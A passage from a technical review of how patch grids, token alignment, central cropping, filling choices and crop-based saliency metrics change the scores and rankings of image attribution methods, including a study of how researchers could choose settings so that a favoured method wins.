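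*Restricting the Flow* (2020) introduces information bottleneck attribution (IBA), which adds noise to an inner layer of the network and measures how much information from each region the prediction needs. To compare IBA with other methods, it scores the same maps twice on the ImageNet validation set, once with 8×8-pixel patches and once with 14×14-pixel patches. The score is the area between the two removal curves, as in SRG, after rescaling the output so that intact images average 1 and fully replaced ones average 0. These are the results for a ResNet-50.

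| Method | 8-pixel patches | 14-pixel patches | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.000 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | +0.012 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | +0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.515 | +0.024 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.485 | 0.502 | +0.017 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | +0.023 |
| Occlusion with 14-pixel squares | 0.228 | 0.231 | +0.003 |
| Occlusion with 8-pixel squares | 0.162 | 0.130 | −0.032 |

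Guided backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

IBA scores best with the smaller patches and Guided Grad-CAM with the larger ones, but the margins are only 0.008 and 0.004, so the two methods are better treated as equal. The last column shows that the methods that assign a separate gradient to every pixel gained most from larger patches, while the smoother maps of IBA and Grad-CAM hardly changed. As in the forty settings, larger patches probably average out some of the noise in gradient maps. On a second network, VGG-16, the same effect moved guided backpropagation from behind two versions of LRP to ahead of both.

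Occlusion also has a patch size, and the version with 8-pixel squares did worse when the test patches grew to 14 pixels. Matching the two sizes is not the only factor, since occlusion with 14-pixel squares did better than the 8-pixel version on both tests. But the match mattered a great deal in another test, sensitivity-n, which hides random parts of the image and correlates the drop in the class score with the map's total for those parts. With test patches of 8 pixels, occlusion with 8-pixel squares was perfect as long as the test hid only a small part of the image, because its scores are exactly the drops that the test measures. A method gets a similar advantage in a linear model when its reference value matches the test's filling.

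The same experiment shows that small patches can make a test uninformative. With single-pixel patches, the correlations of all methods lay in the lowest tenth of the scale and were hard to tell apart. They reached about 0.3 with 8-pixel patches.

### More than 300 versions of one kind of explanation

Many attribution methods, including RISE and LIME, also hide groups of pixels to compute the map itself. Each method forms these groups in its own way, but papers usually compare only whole methods. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) separated the methods into steps and recombined them.

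1. Segmenting: divide the image into segments, either a grid of 7 by 7 squares or 49 segments from an algorithm called SLIC. SLIC places 49 centres, assigns each pixel to the centre closest to it in colour and position, moves the centres and repeats until the segments settle. The segments therefore tend to follow the outlines of objects.
2. Sampling: choose which segments to hide in each altered image. The options are one segment, all but one, a random half, or "entropic" sampling, which starts with images where almost nothing or almost everything is hidden.
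3. Perturbing: fade the hidden segments towards the average colour of the dataset, with soft edges.
4. Predicting: run the network on every altered image.
5. Attributing: turn the outputs into one score for each segment.

The last step can use any of four formulas with any of the sampling options. RISE takes the average output when the segment is visible. Prediction difference analysis (PDA) takes the original output minus the average output when the segment is hidden. LIME uses the weights of its linear model, and SHAP fits the same model but gives more weight to images with very few or very many hidden segments.

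A final option turns segment scores into pixel scores. If w is a segment's score and M is how strongly hiding that segment fades a given pixel, the pixel's score is

Σ w·M / Σ M,

where the sums run over all segments. A pixel in the middle of a segment gets nearly that segment's score, and a pixel on a border gets a mixture.

Pihlgren and Främling tested more than 300 combinations on one ImageNet photograph from each of the 1,000 classes, using AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. This took almost a billion network runs. The table gives SRG in per cent, averaged over the networks and sampling options.

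| Segments | Scores | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | per segment | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| Grid | per pixel | 16.3 | 16.5 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| SLIC | per segment | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC | per pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

LIME's SRG rises from 14.9% in the first row to 18.2% in the last, where the four formulas differ by only 1.2 points. Comparing LIME on SLIC segments with RISE on a square grid would make LIME look better, although RISE scores higher in every row.

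Even the 1.2-point gap between PDA and RISE comes from sampling. If the evaluator uses every combination of hidden segments, the model's average output with a segment visible and its average output with that segment hidden add up to the same constant for every segment, so the two formulas rank the segments identically. With random sampling, PDA and RISE had the same average SRG at every sample size. They differed only with entropic sampling, where PDA scored 9.0% and RISE 15.0% on 400 altered images.

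The number of altered images had a larger effect than segmentation or smoothing, which the study's title credits. With random sampling, RISE's formula scored 16.0% with 50 images, 22.9% with 400 and 25.6% with several thousand. The formula also matters when there are few images. With 50 random images, LIME and SHAP fell to 6.8%, because they have to estimate 49 weights and a constant from 50 outputs, which leaves almost no extra data to average out errors.

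*REVEX* (2024), a study of similar methods for video, also recommends analysing segmentation, removal and the final summary separately. It used the same number of segments and samples and the same type of filling for all its methods.

Pihlgren and Främling varied the grid used to build the map but scored every map with the same test. The test ranked single pixels, replaced them with the image's average colour and recorded the model's output for ten versions of the image, from intact to fully replaced. The study therefore doesn't show how the test's own patch grid affects the ranking of the maps, or whether SLIC would keep its lead if the pixels were replaced with something else.

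The ten steps have two smaller consequences. The first and last images are the same for every map, so even a perfect map could score at most 80%, and the scores are not comparable with SRG measured in finer steps. Each step also removes a ninth of the image, or about 5.4 cells of a 7 by 7 grid. With a per-segment map, each of the eight intermediate images therefore has one cell that is only partly removed. All pixels in that cell have the same score, so they are removed in what Pihlgren and Främling call an "arbitrary deterministic order". Pixel scores avoid most of these ties, which may explain a little of their advantage, though only one cell in 49 is affected at a time.

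### A finer explanation grid can help one score and hurt the other

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the number of grid cells in the explanation. Its method hides random sets of cells and measures the statistical dependence between the output and each cell's visibility with HSIC. The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the network MobileNetV2, with black filling for both curves.

| Cells per side | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
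|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.097 | 0.402 |
| 9 | 0.092 | 0.354 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.340 |

A finer grid improved deletion scores and worsened insertion scores. According to the paper, this is because deletion rewards sharp maps, which hit the most important region immediately, while insertion rewards spread-out maps, which also restore secondary evidence. It gives the same reason for HSIC beating RISE on deletion with a ResNet50 (0.105 against 0.114) but losing to it on insertion (0.481 against 0.554).

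Another possible explanation is that finer maps may produce more scattered holes, which could lower the output on both curves by making the image harder for the network to classify, as with the speckled leaf. This would improve the deletion score and worsen the insertion score even if the map reflected the network equally well. The results fit this explanation too. From 6 to 10 cells per side, insertion fell by 0.062 and deletion by only 0.007, so the area between the curves shrank. Scoring a random patch order at each patch size would help separate the two explanations.

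### Patches that follow the image

Segments that follow outlines raised SRG in the study by Pihlgren and Främling, but there are many ways to draw such segments. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, ran LIME on biological images with four segmentation algorithms and found that the areas it selected varied strongly with the algorithm. Quick-Shift, LIME's default, agreed least with the areas a person had marked, and Compact-Watershed agreed most. This comparison measures plausibility, so it doesn't show which algorithm gives the most faithful map.

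The size of these segments also matters. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) averaged gradient maps within superpixels of different sizes. Small superpixels made the maps much more stable and lowered their score on a faithfulness measure only slightly, but very large ones could reduce both stability and the faithfulness score.

The shape of an irregular patch can also reveal the content it covers, as a goldfish-shaped hole does. *Inpainting Insights* reports that, on a photograph of a sticking plaster, LIME failed to identify the plaster as the most important superpixel with any of eight filling colours, including black and the image's average colour. The paper gives two possible causes, a filling too similar to the original and a superpixel whose shape reveals its content.

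The same problem can make a map look worse than random. In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), methods based on superpixels did worse than a random control when the test hid the marked regions of ImageNet photographs, but did well when it showed only those regions. The paper suggests that hiding a superpixel preserves the object's outline, while the random control hid smoother shapes that distorted the object more. If so, the control had an advantage unrelated to the choice of region. A random order is a fair control only if it removes the same patches as the method under test.

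Some tests also use irregular patches. *IROF* (2020) removes whole segments because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, so removing a single pixel takes away little information. IROF forms its segments with SLIC, as *Relational Local Explanations* (2022) explains, and ranks them by their average score in the map. This averaging loses nothing from an explanation computed on the same segments, but it mixes scores from several cells when the map was computed on a square grid. Using the same patches as the test could therefore help an SLIC-based method, as it helped occlusion with 8-pixel squares.

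### How RISE shifts its masks

A grid also has a position. The original version of RISE varies it at random, in the following steps.

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and make each cell visible or hidden with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which turns the sharp borders between cells into gradual transitions.
3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels, starting at a random point up to 32 pixels from the top and left edges.
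4. Apply the mask to the image. Because its soft borders leave some pixels partly visible, each output counts towards a pixel's score in proportion to the mask's value there.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. They describe the cells as 32 pixels wide, but seven cells stretched over 256 pixels are nearly 37 pixels wide. They chose a coarse grid because hiding pixels independently could change the output in misleading ways and would allow far too many masks to sample well. Even a 7 by 7 grid allows 2⁴⁹ masks, or about 560 trillion.

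Without the random shift, a feature's score would depend on where it lies in the image relative to the grid. Suppose the network recognises a dog by its eye. If the eye fits inside one cell, half of the masks hide it completely, ignoring the soft borders. If four cells meet in the middle of the eye, all four have to be hidden, which happens in only one mask in 16. Random shifts move the borders from mask to mask, so the effect largely averages out.

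Occlusion can do something similar with overlapping squares. In the version that Petsiuk and colleagues compared with RISE, a square 64 pixels wide moved across the image 8 pixels at a time, so every part of the image was near the middle of the square in some positions and near its edge in others.

Pihlgren and Främling left the shift out of their version of RISE, so their study can't show how much the shift contributes. The original RISE can add up shifted masks because it scores pixels directly, but the other formulas need a fixed list of segments.

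Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, replaced the shifts with irregular patches. The method scatters random points over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest point, which divides the image into polygons called Voronoi cells. It repeats this many times, so the borders still fall in different places. On the ImageNet validation set, this modestly improved on RISE's insertion and deletion results in every configuration tested, with larger gains for images with several objects of the same class. Another measure, whether the map's highest point lies inside a box drawn around the object, improved only with large cells.

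Sakowicz also describes a trade-off in the size of RISE's cells. With fewer than about 6 cells per side, the maps settle quickly but are coarse. With more than 12, they are noisy unless the method uses more than 10,000 masks.

### Patches and tokens

In a vision transformer, the position of the patch grid also matters because the model divides the image into tokens. With a 224-pixel input and 16-pixel tokens, a 32-pixel patch in the top left corner covers exactly four tokens. If the patch is moved 8 pixels down and 8 pixels to the right, it still contains 1,024 pixels, but it now covers all of one token, half of each of four others and a quarter of each of four more. The filling therefore reaches nine tokens, eight of which contain both original and replaced pixels.

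A grid of 32-pixel patches does not line up with 14-pixel tokens, because none of its inner borders (at 32, 64, 96, 128, 160 and 192 pixels) falls on a multiple of 14. Each patch touches between 9 and 16 tokens and completely covers only one, two or four of them. The same 7 by 7 grid therefore removes only whole tokens in one transformer but also parts of tokens in another, which makes the two models' scores hard to compare.

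With the shifted patch, attention masking and token dropping also cannot remove exactly the intended area. Removing all nine tokens would remove more than twice that area, and removing only the fully covered token would remove a quarter of it.

Several recent tests avoid the problem by making the patches coincide with the tokens. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, tested a transformer with 16-pixel tokens by replacing its 196 patches one by one. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) does the same because its maps have only one score per token. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) used 32-pixel blocks for all its ImageNet models in its main experiments. These blocks match the tokens of one of its transformers, ViT-B/32, but the convolutional networks in the comparison have no tokens.

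The position of the token grid appears to affect what a transformer computes. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) shifted the image under a fixed token grid by half a token horizontally, vertically and in both directions, ran the model at all four positions, then realigned and averaged the outputs. This improved the main score for labelling every pixel, estimating depth and matching points between photographs. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, the overlap between predicted and true labels rose from 52.90% to 53.53%. Averaging over four ordinary shifts gave 53.22%, so about half of the gain came from averaging over shifted copies in general.

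Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grid2Matrix*, examined token borders more directly. They showed pictures of coloured grids to the image encoders of vision-language models and trained a small network to recover each cell's colour from the encoder's output. The pictures were always 512 pixels wide and the tokens 16 pixels, so only the cell size changed. Colours were easiest to recover for cells inside a token and hardest for cells cut by a token border. They were harder to recover from a grid of 64 by 64 cells than from slightly misaligned grids with nearly the same number of cells, because every cell in the 64 by 64 grid touched a token border.

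Both studies measured predictions or recoverable information, not explanations. They make it plausible that a deletion score also depends on where the patches lie relative to the tokens, since a half-replaced token differs from both an intact one and a fully replaced one. But none of these studies shifted the grid in a deletion test while keeping the patch size fixed, so we don't know whether the effect is large enough to change the ranking of real attribution methods.

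An evaluator could check whether the ranking changes with grid position by repeating the deletion test at four positions, as Ercan did for predictions, though this takes four times the computation. If the ranking does change, averaging over the positions is safer than choosing one. In the four-pixel example, P does worse than a random order by 1 at the first position and better by 1 at the second, while Q does the reverse, so the two methods tie on average.

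## The central crop: image regions that the model never receives

Comparing grid positions makes sense only if the patches and the tokens refer to the same image. Often they don't, because most image classifiers receive only a square from the middle of the photograph. Removing a patch outside that square can't change the output, but it still counts as a step in the test.

### How much of a photograph reaches the model

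The usual preprocessing for ImageNet classifiers resizes the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts out the central 224 by 224 pixels. A square photograph loses 23% of its area, and wider photographs lose more.

| Photograph | After resizing | Crop starts at (from left, from top) | Area lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 500 | 256 × 256 | 16, 16 | 23% |
| 640 × 480 | 341 × 256 | 58 or 59, 16 | 43% |
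| 1920 × 1080 | 455 × 256 | 115 or 116, 16 | 57% |

The starting point in the wide photographs depends on how the software rounds half a pixel.

Suppose an evaluator tests a transformer that uses 16-pixel tokens by laying a grid of 16-pixel patches over the resized image, starting in the top left corner. In the square photograph, the crop begins exactly one patch in from each edge, so every patch inside it coincides with a token. In the 640 by 480 photograph, the crop begins 58 or 59 pixels from the left. Neither is a multiple of 16, so most patches inside the crop cover 10 or 11 pixel columns of one token and 5 or 6 of its neighbour. With the same patch size, the test therefore removes whole tokens from some photographs and parts of tokens from others.

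### Steps that change nothing

On the 640 by 480 photograph, this grid has 22 by 16 patches, or 352 in total, and 142 of them lie entirely outside the crop. The four-patch example from the first section can show how such patches affect a deletion score. Method A averaged 0.35 there and method B 0.51, so A was better. We now add two patches that the network never receives.

| Removal order | Outputs | Average |
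|---|---|---|
| A, unseen patches first | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.51 |
| A, unseen patches last | 0.90, 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.26 |
| B, unseen patches last | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.38 |

If A's map happens to give the unseen patches high scores, A does worse than B even though it orders the visible patches better. Insertion has the same problem, because restoring an unseen patch early leaves the output low for another step.

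Unseen patches also weaken the comparison with a random order. Suppose a random order of the four visible patches averages 0.48. Inserting two unseen patches at random positions in that order leaves the expected score at 0.48. A map that scores the visible patches at random and the unseen ones at zero gets 0.36. It beats the random order by 0.12 only because it marks where the crop is, which is the same for every photograph of that shape and gives no information about the prediction.

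Whether a real method gains or loses depends on how it scores pixels that the model never receives.

| Map over the whole photograph | Score of an unseen pixel | When the test removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient, traced back through the preprocessing | zero | last |
| Gradient times input, with signs | zero | after the positive scores, before the negative ones |
| RISE, with masks over the whole photograph | close to the average output over all masks | among visible pixels that hardly matter |
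| Map of the crop, stretched over the photograph | the score of some other pixel | at any point |

The absolute gradient therefore has an advantage over RISE in this test even if both rank the visible pixels equally well.

### Masking before or after preprocessing

If an evaluator fills patches in the original file, the later resizing also changes the fill. In a 640 by 480 photograph, a 30-pixel patch shrinks to 16 pixels. With the usual smoothing filter, each of the 60 edge pixels, out of 256 in the patch, then takes roughly an eighth of its value from outside the patch. This softens the border, which may make the image look less strange, but it also mixes a little of the original image into the fill.

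Large files cause more serious problems. Resizing a 4000 by 3000 photograph shrinks each side almost twelvefold, so a blur with a radius of 10 pixels shrinks to less than one pixel and removes hardly anything. Independent random noise turns into nearly even grey, because each pixel that the model receives averages more than a hundred pixels of the file. Two papers that both report "blur" or "noise" may have used quite different fillings if one altered the file and the other altered the model input.

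The order of the steps also affects what filling with zero does: it produces black before normalisation and the average colour after it. Black is about −2 after the usual normalisation, and in the linear model, changing the fill value from 0 to −1 was enough to reverse which method did better.

The remedy is to resize, crop and normalise the image first, then define the map, the patches and the replacement on the processed image. Every patch can then affect the output, a 16-pixel grid starts where the tokens start, and the replacement no longer depends on the original image's dimensions.

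A viewer of the map also needs to see where the image was cropped. On the 640 by 480 photograph, the model receives only a square of about 420 by 420 pixels, starting 109 pixels from the left and 30 from the top. To align the map with the photograph, the software adds the crop's starting point in the resized image to each position, then multiplies by 480/256. It should also mark the border of the square. Otherwise, a viewer might conclude that the margins were unimportant to the model, when the model never received them.

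Kuturin and colleagues made and corrected an error of this kind. Their detector of AI-generated images resizes the shorter side of a photograph to 336 pixels and keeps only the central square. An earlier version of their scoring code stretched the resulting 24 by 24 relevance map over the whole photograph. In a photograph with a 3:4 aspect ratio, this moves a feature at the edge of the square by an eighth of the longer side, and only the middle stays in place. The corrected code assigns zero relevance to everything outside the square. The error affected their test of whether the maps find edited regions, so we cannot infer from it how much a faithfulness ranking would change.

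Their detector has two inputs. It combines the output of a transformer, which receives the resized square, with 44 statistics computed from a central crop at the original resolution. The same patch corresponds to different pixels in each input, so an evaluator has to decide whether to remove it from both. The choice may matter little for this detector, because adding the statistics improved its validation score by only 0.0009.

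### What published tests report

The only measured effect of the preprocessing is on localisation, or finding the object in the picture. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, noticed that papers on this task resized images in two ways. Some resized the shorter side to 224 pixels and took the central square. Others squeezed the whole photograph into 224 by 224 pixels, which distorts its shape.

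Their score counts a predicted box as correct if the area it shares with a human-drawn box is more than half of the two boxes' combined area. With the central square, no prediction can be correct if more than half of the object's box lies outside the crop. Yet switching between the two policies changed the localisation error of their own method by only 0.6%.

That is small compared with the error of 36.1%. But if the 0.6% means percentage points, as seems likely, it equals their method's lead over the best earlier method trained without box annotations, which had an error of 36.7%. Ten training runs of their method differed by only 0.3 points. So a different resizing policy could account for a narrow lead.

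We can't apply the 0.6% to removal tests, because it measures agreement with boxes that people drew, not faithfulness. The crop in this comparison was also milder than the usual one, since it removes nothing from a square photograph and 25% of a 640 by 480 one.

Some recent papers handle the crop carefully. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compares 15 attribution methods, including versions of integrated gradients that follow a path of generated images. It uses the standard 256-pixel resize and 224-pixel crop, applies the same steps to the object boxes, and runs deletion and insertion on the 224-pixel image. The image generators work at 256 by 256 pixels, so Kavak and Wachinger shrink each generated image to 224 by 224 and replace the last one on the path with the exact image that the classifier received.

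*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), a method that explains a transformer's decisions with a small set of recurring image parts, also transfers the object boxes to the crop. One of its scores divides the share of the marked area inside the box by the share of the image that the box covers, so a random map should get 1. This works only if both shares refer to the crop. Suppose a box covers 20% of a resized 341 by 256 image and lies entirely within the crop. It then covers 34.8% of the crop, so a random map of the crop would have 34.8% of its marked area inside the box. Dividing by 20% would give this map a score of 1.74 and make it look informative.

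Other papers describe their image preprocessing only in part. Brocki and Chung, for example, describe how they scaled the pixel values in their removal tests, but not how they resized or cropped the photographs.

None of these papers measured whether the crop changes the ranking of attribution methods on a faithfulness test. The arithmetic shows that it could if the patches cover the whole photograph, but nobody has shown how often it does. An evaluator could find out by scoring the same methods with patches on the whole photograph and again with patches on the model input, then comparing the rankings separately for square and wide photographs.

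### Cropping as the test

Cropping can also replace the removal test. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) proposed a saliency metric that needs no filling, because any filling may add evidence of its own.

1. Find the smallest rectangle that contains everything the map marks as important.
2. Cut out this rectangle and enlarge it to the size of the model input, ignoring its original proportions.
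3. Run the model and record p, the probability of the class being explained.
4. Calculate log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p), where a is the rectangle's share of the image area.

A lower score is better. The lower limit of 0.05 keeps tiny rectangles from getting extreme scores.

The score is the logarithm of the ratio of area to probability, so halving the area makes up for halving the probability. With natural logarithms, a rectangle that covers 5% of the image and gives a probability of 0.3 scores −3.00 + 1.20, or about −1.79. One that covers 25% and gives a probability of 0.8 scores −1.39 + 0.22, or about −1.16. Lower scores are better, so the small rectangle ranks first despite its much lower probability. Even with a probability of 1, the larger one would score only −1.39.

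Dabkowski and Gal tested several rectangles with the classifier GoogLeNet on ImageNet.

| Rectangle | Saliency metric |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 1.366 |
| Central box with half the area | 0.645 |
| From the plain gradient | 0.451 |
| From their own method | 0.318 |
| Object boxes drawn by people | 0.284 |

The boxes drawn by people score best, even though they don't depend on the network. The central box depends on neither the image nor the network, yet it improves on the whole image by 0.721. Halving the area accounts for 0.693 of that, and the rest comes from the network's slightly better predictions on the enlarged centre.

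Their own method also has an advantage in this comparison because they trained it to mark a small area from which the classifier can still recognise the object, and the metric measures nearly the same two things.

In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained many versions of a network that marks important image regions. On their development images, the best version they list scored −0.03 on the saliency metric, where lower is better. A central box covering half the image scored −0.09, beating every trained version, although its localisation error of 68.1% was worse than nearly all of theirs.

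Dabkowski and Gal measured an error of only 46.3% for such a box. For a box around the whole image, their error is the higher one, at 59.7% compared with 50.9% in the later paper. A central crop would shift both errors in these directions, because it makes objects fill more of the frame. But the two papers also used different images, so the crop may not be the reason.

The metric tests whether a region is enough for the prediction, not whether the map includes everything the model used. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) points out that the metric penalises a map that marks a whole dog compared with one that marks only the face. If the classifier used the whole dog, the more faithful map gets the worse score. Using a rectangle also causes problems when the evidence lies in separate places. With two goldfish in opposite corners, a map that marks both needs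 a rectangle almost as large as the image, while a map that misses one gets a small rectangle and a better score.

### Changed scale and proportions

A test without filling can still produce images unlike those used in training. A square with 5% of the area of a 224-pixel image is 50 pixels wide, so the test enlarges it about 4.5 times, which makes it blurry. A strip 100 pixels wide and 25 pixels high has the same area, but the test stretches it 2.2 times horizontally and 9 times vertically, so a dog in it would look four times too tall for its width. The usual training recipe for ImageNet classifiers includes random crops with between 8% and 100% of the area and modest changes of shape. Most networks have therefore been trained on moderately enlarged crops, but not on strips stretched this much.

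Enlarging a region can also raise the probability by making a small object easier to recognise. The score then reflects the change in size as well as the choice of region.

*Inpainting Insights* used the saliency metric to compare three versions of LIME on 100 ImageNet photographs and the classifier InceptionV3. Ordinary LIME fills hidden superpixels with their average colour, LIME-G uses an older inpainter, and LILI, the paper's own method, uses a newer one. The two inpainting versions can also widen each hole by a few pixels. The metric is a sensible choice in one respect, because it doesn't fill in hidden regions and so can't favour a method for using the same filling as the test.

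| Method | Not widened | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LILI | −1.766 | −1.816 | −1.733 | −1.692 |
| LIME-G | −1.637 | −1.699 | −1.647 | −1.744 |
| LIME | −1.625 | | | |

With holes widened by 3 pixels, LILI has the best average score. It leads ordinary LIME by 0.191, the difference between recognising the object with certainty from 16% of the image and from 20%. But the scores vary widely between photographs, with the middle half spanning more than 1 point for every method, and the paper reports no test of the paired differences. With holes widened by 8 pixels, LIME-G does better than LILI, so the ranking of the two inpainters depends on how much the holes are widened.

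The evaluation also tries 20 thresholds for what counts as marked on each map and keeps the best score for each photograph. A map with many different values can produce up to 20 different rectangles, while a map with one uniform region produces only one or two. The comparison doesn't include a random map, which could be scored at the same 20 thresholds.

The score also depends on how the image area is defined. If the map covers only the central crop of a 640 by 480 photograph, measuring the rectangle against the whole resized image instead of the crop lowers the map's score by 0.55, unless the 5% limit applies. This shift is almost three times LILI's lead over LIME. Within one photograph, it is the same for all methods above the limit, so it rarely affects their order, but it makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

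Comparison with random crops is one way to check whether an attribution map contributes anything. *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* (2026) uses attribution maps and a segmentation model to cut object-like parts out of photographs, then gives only these parts to a model that guesses where the photograph was taken. As a control, it repeats the test with random crops ten times per image. The crops chosen with attribution maps did better than the random crops in every configuration, across four attribution methods and three segmentation models.

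A central box is a stricter control, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. When Kuturin and colleagues compared maps with the outlines of AI-edited regions, a blob in the centre scored 0.462, about the same as the best attribution map (0.466) and far above a random map (0.170). But blurring the centre did not clearly lower the detector's output more than blurring random regions did.

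## Choosing the settings so that a given method wins

An evaluator has to choose a filling, a patch grid and a removal order, and can cite earlier papers for many combinations. The forty-setting study produced 17 different rankings under one removal order and 23 under the other. Someone who wants a particular method to win could therefore try several common settings and publish the most favourable result. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, December 2024) tested how well this works.

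The paper's opening example uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to compare LRP, saliency and KernelSHAP (the linear-model version of SHAP). The scores are for deletion, where lower is better, and the two columns differ only in the filling.

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moves from last place to first when the replacement changes from noise to blur. The blank paper around the digit may be part of the reason, because noise puts grey specks on it while blur leaves most of it blank. Saliency ranks pixels by gradient alone, whether or not they contain ink, so blank pixels may be among the first replaced. Replacing them with noise can lower the output, but blurring them changes almost nothing.

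### The two searches

Wickstrøm and colleagues collected settings that other papers commonly use. The evaluator can replace 14, 28 or 56 pixels per step (112, 224 or 448 on ImageNet) with uniform noise, normally distributed noise or blur, and can normalise the map's scores or leave them as they are. This gives 18 combinations, few enough to try them all. The test ranks pixels separately, so the study varies the step size but not the patch grid.

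The first search looks for the setting that gives one method its best score. This would help an author who compares a new method with numbers copied from other papers. The second search looks for the setting that most favours one method over its rivals. For a score where higher is better, the paper writes this as maximising

F(m) − Σ F(m′),

where F(m) is the score of the favoured method and the sum runs over its rivals. For deletion the signs are reversed. Taken literally, this formula with two rivals would also reward a setting for raising all the scores together. The published results fit a slightly different rule, which maximises the method's lead over the average of its rivals.

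The first search lowered every method's score on every dataset, by between 66% and 82%. Much of this drop comes from how the score is calculated. A digit image has 784 pixels, so removing 28 at a time takes 28 steps. A score of 25 must be a total over those steps, because an average probability can't exceed 1. Doubling the step size halves the number of steps and so roughly halves the score, regardless of the map. Dividing the score by the number of steps would remove this effect.

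The second search is more informative because it compares methods within the same setting. The table shows which method ranked first in a typical setting from the literature and after each search.

| Dataset | Typical setting | Search for LRP | Search for saliency | Search for KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | saliency | LRP | saliency | saliency |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | saliency | saliency | saliency | saliency |
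| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | LRP | LRP | saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | saliency | saliency | saliency | saliency |

In eight of the twelve searches, the chosen method did not already lead in the typical setting, and three of those eight found settings that put it first. On PneumoniaMNIST, each of the three methods can win under some settings, but saliency and KernelSHAP each beat the other by only about 2%, and the paper gives no error margins for these scores.

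On ImageNet, saliency stayed first throughout, but the search for settings that favor KernelSHAP reduced saliency's lead over it from 3% to 0.6%, which an author could present as a tie. On FashionMNIST, the searches for saliency and KernelSHAP ended with identical sets of scores, in which saliency came first and KernelSHAP second. KernelSHAP still beat the average of its rivals because LRP did so badly.

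The experiment is small, with only three attribution methods, and it uses LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, for three of the four datasets. The ImageNet results come from a ResNet18 and only 100 images, so chance may have contributed to the smaller differences. But Wickstrøm and colleagues kept the removal order fixed and left out black and mean-colour fillings. An author who also varied the order and tried those fillings would have more chances to find a favourable setting.

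### Selection without intent

These searches show what deliberate selection could achieve, but they are not evidence that anyone has done it. An author can also arrive at favorable settings innocently, without a search. Suppose a new method loses when tested with a black filling, and the author suspects that black is unsuitable for these images. The author switches to blur, the method wins, and the paper reports blur. Each step is defensible, but the author would probably not have questioned the black filling if the method had won with it.

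Trying a few settings can be enough to find one where a given method wins. Suppose three methods are equally good and chance decides which comes first in each setting. The probability that a given method wins in at least one of three independent settings is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. The true figure would be lower because real settings share the same images and maps, so they are not independent.

A published paper looks the same whether a favorable setting was chosen innocently or deliberately, but the remedies differ. Choosing the setting before seeing any results prevents the innocent case, but it does not stop someone who searches first and then announces the choice. Reporting results for every setting helps against both. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) recommended testing new methods with several fillings, because results on ImageNet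 varied with the filling.

### Averaging ranks over the accepted settings

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks M methods from 0 (best) to M − 1 (worst) in every accepted setting, divides each rank by M, and averages the results for each method. With three methods, a method gets 0, 0.33 or 0.67 in each setting, and a lower average is better. The last column adds the standard deviation of the ranks.

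| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | ImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.14 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |
| Saliency | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 ± 0.30 |

Saliency led in the typical setting on three of the four datasets but comes last overall here. LRP and KernelSHAP have almost equal average ranks but different spreads. With three methods, a rank that averages about 0.33 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.33. KernelSHAP is close to that limit, so it must usually come first or last, although its average suggests that it usually comes second.

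The ImageNet column is hard to reconcile with the searches. LRP's average rank of 0.26 is below 0.33, so LRP came first in some settings. Yet the search for the setting that most favours LRP returned one where saliency beats it, 123.93 to 128.02. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 0.00 for LRP's ImageNet rank, which is impossible with an average of 0.26, because ranks that never vary can only average 0, 0.33 or 0.67. These figures need checking before anyone uses them to choose a method.

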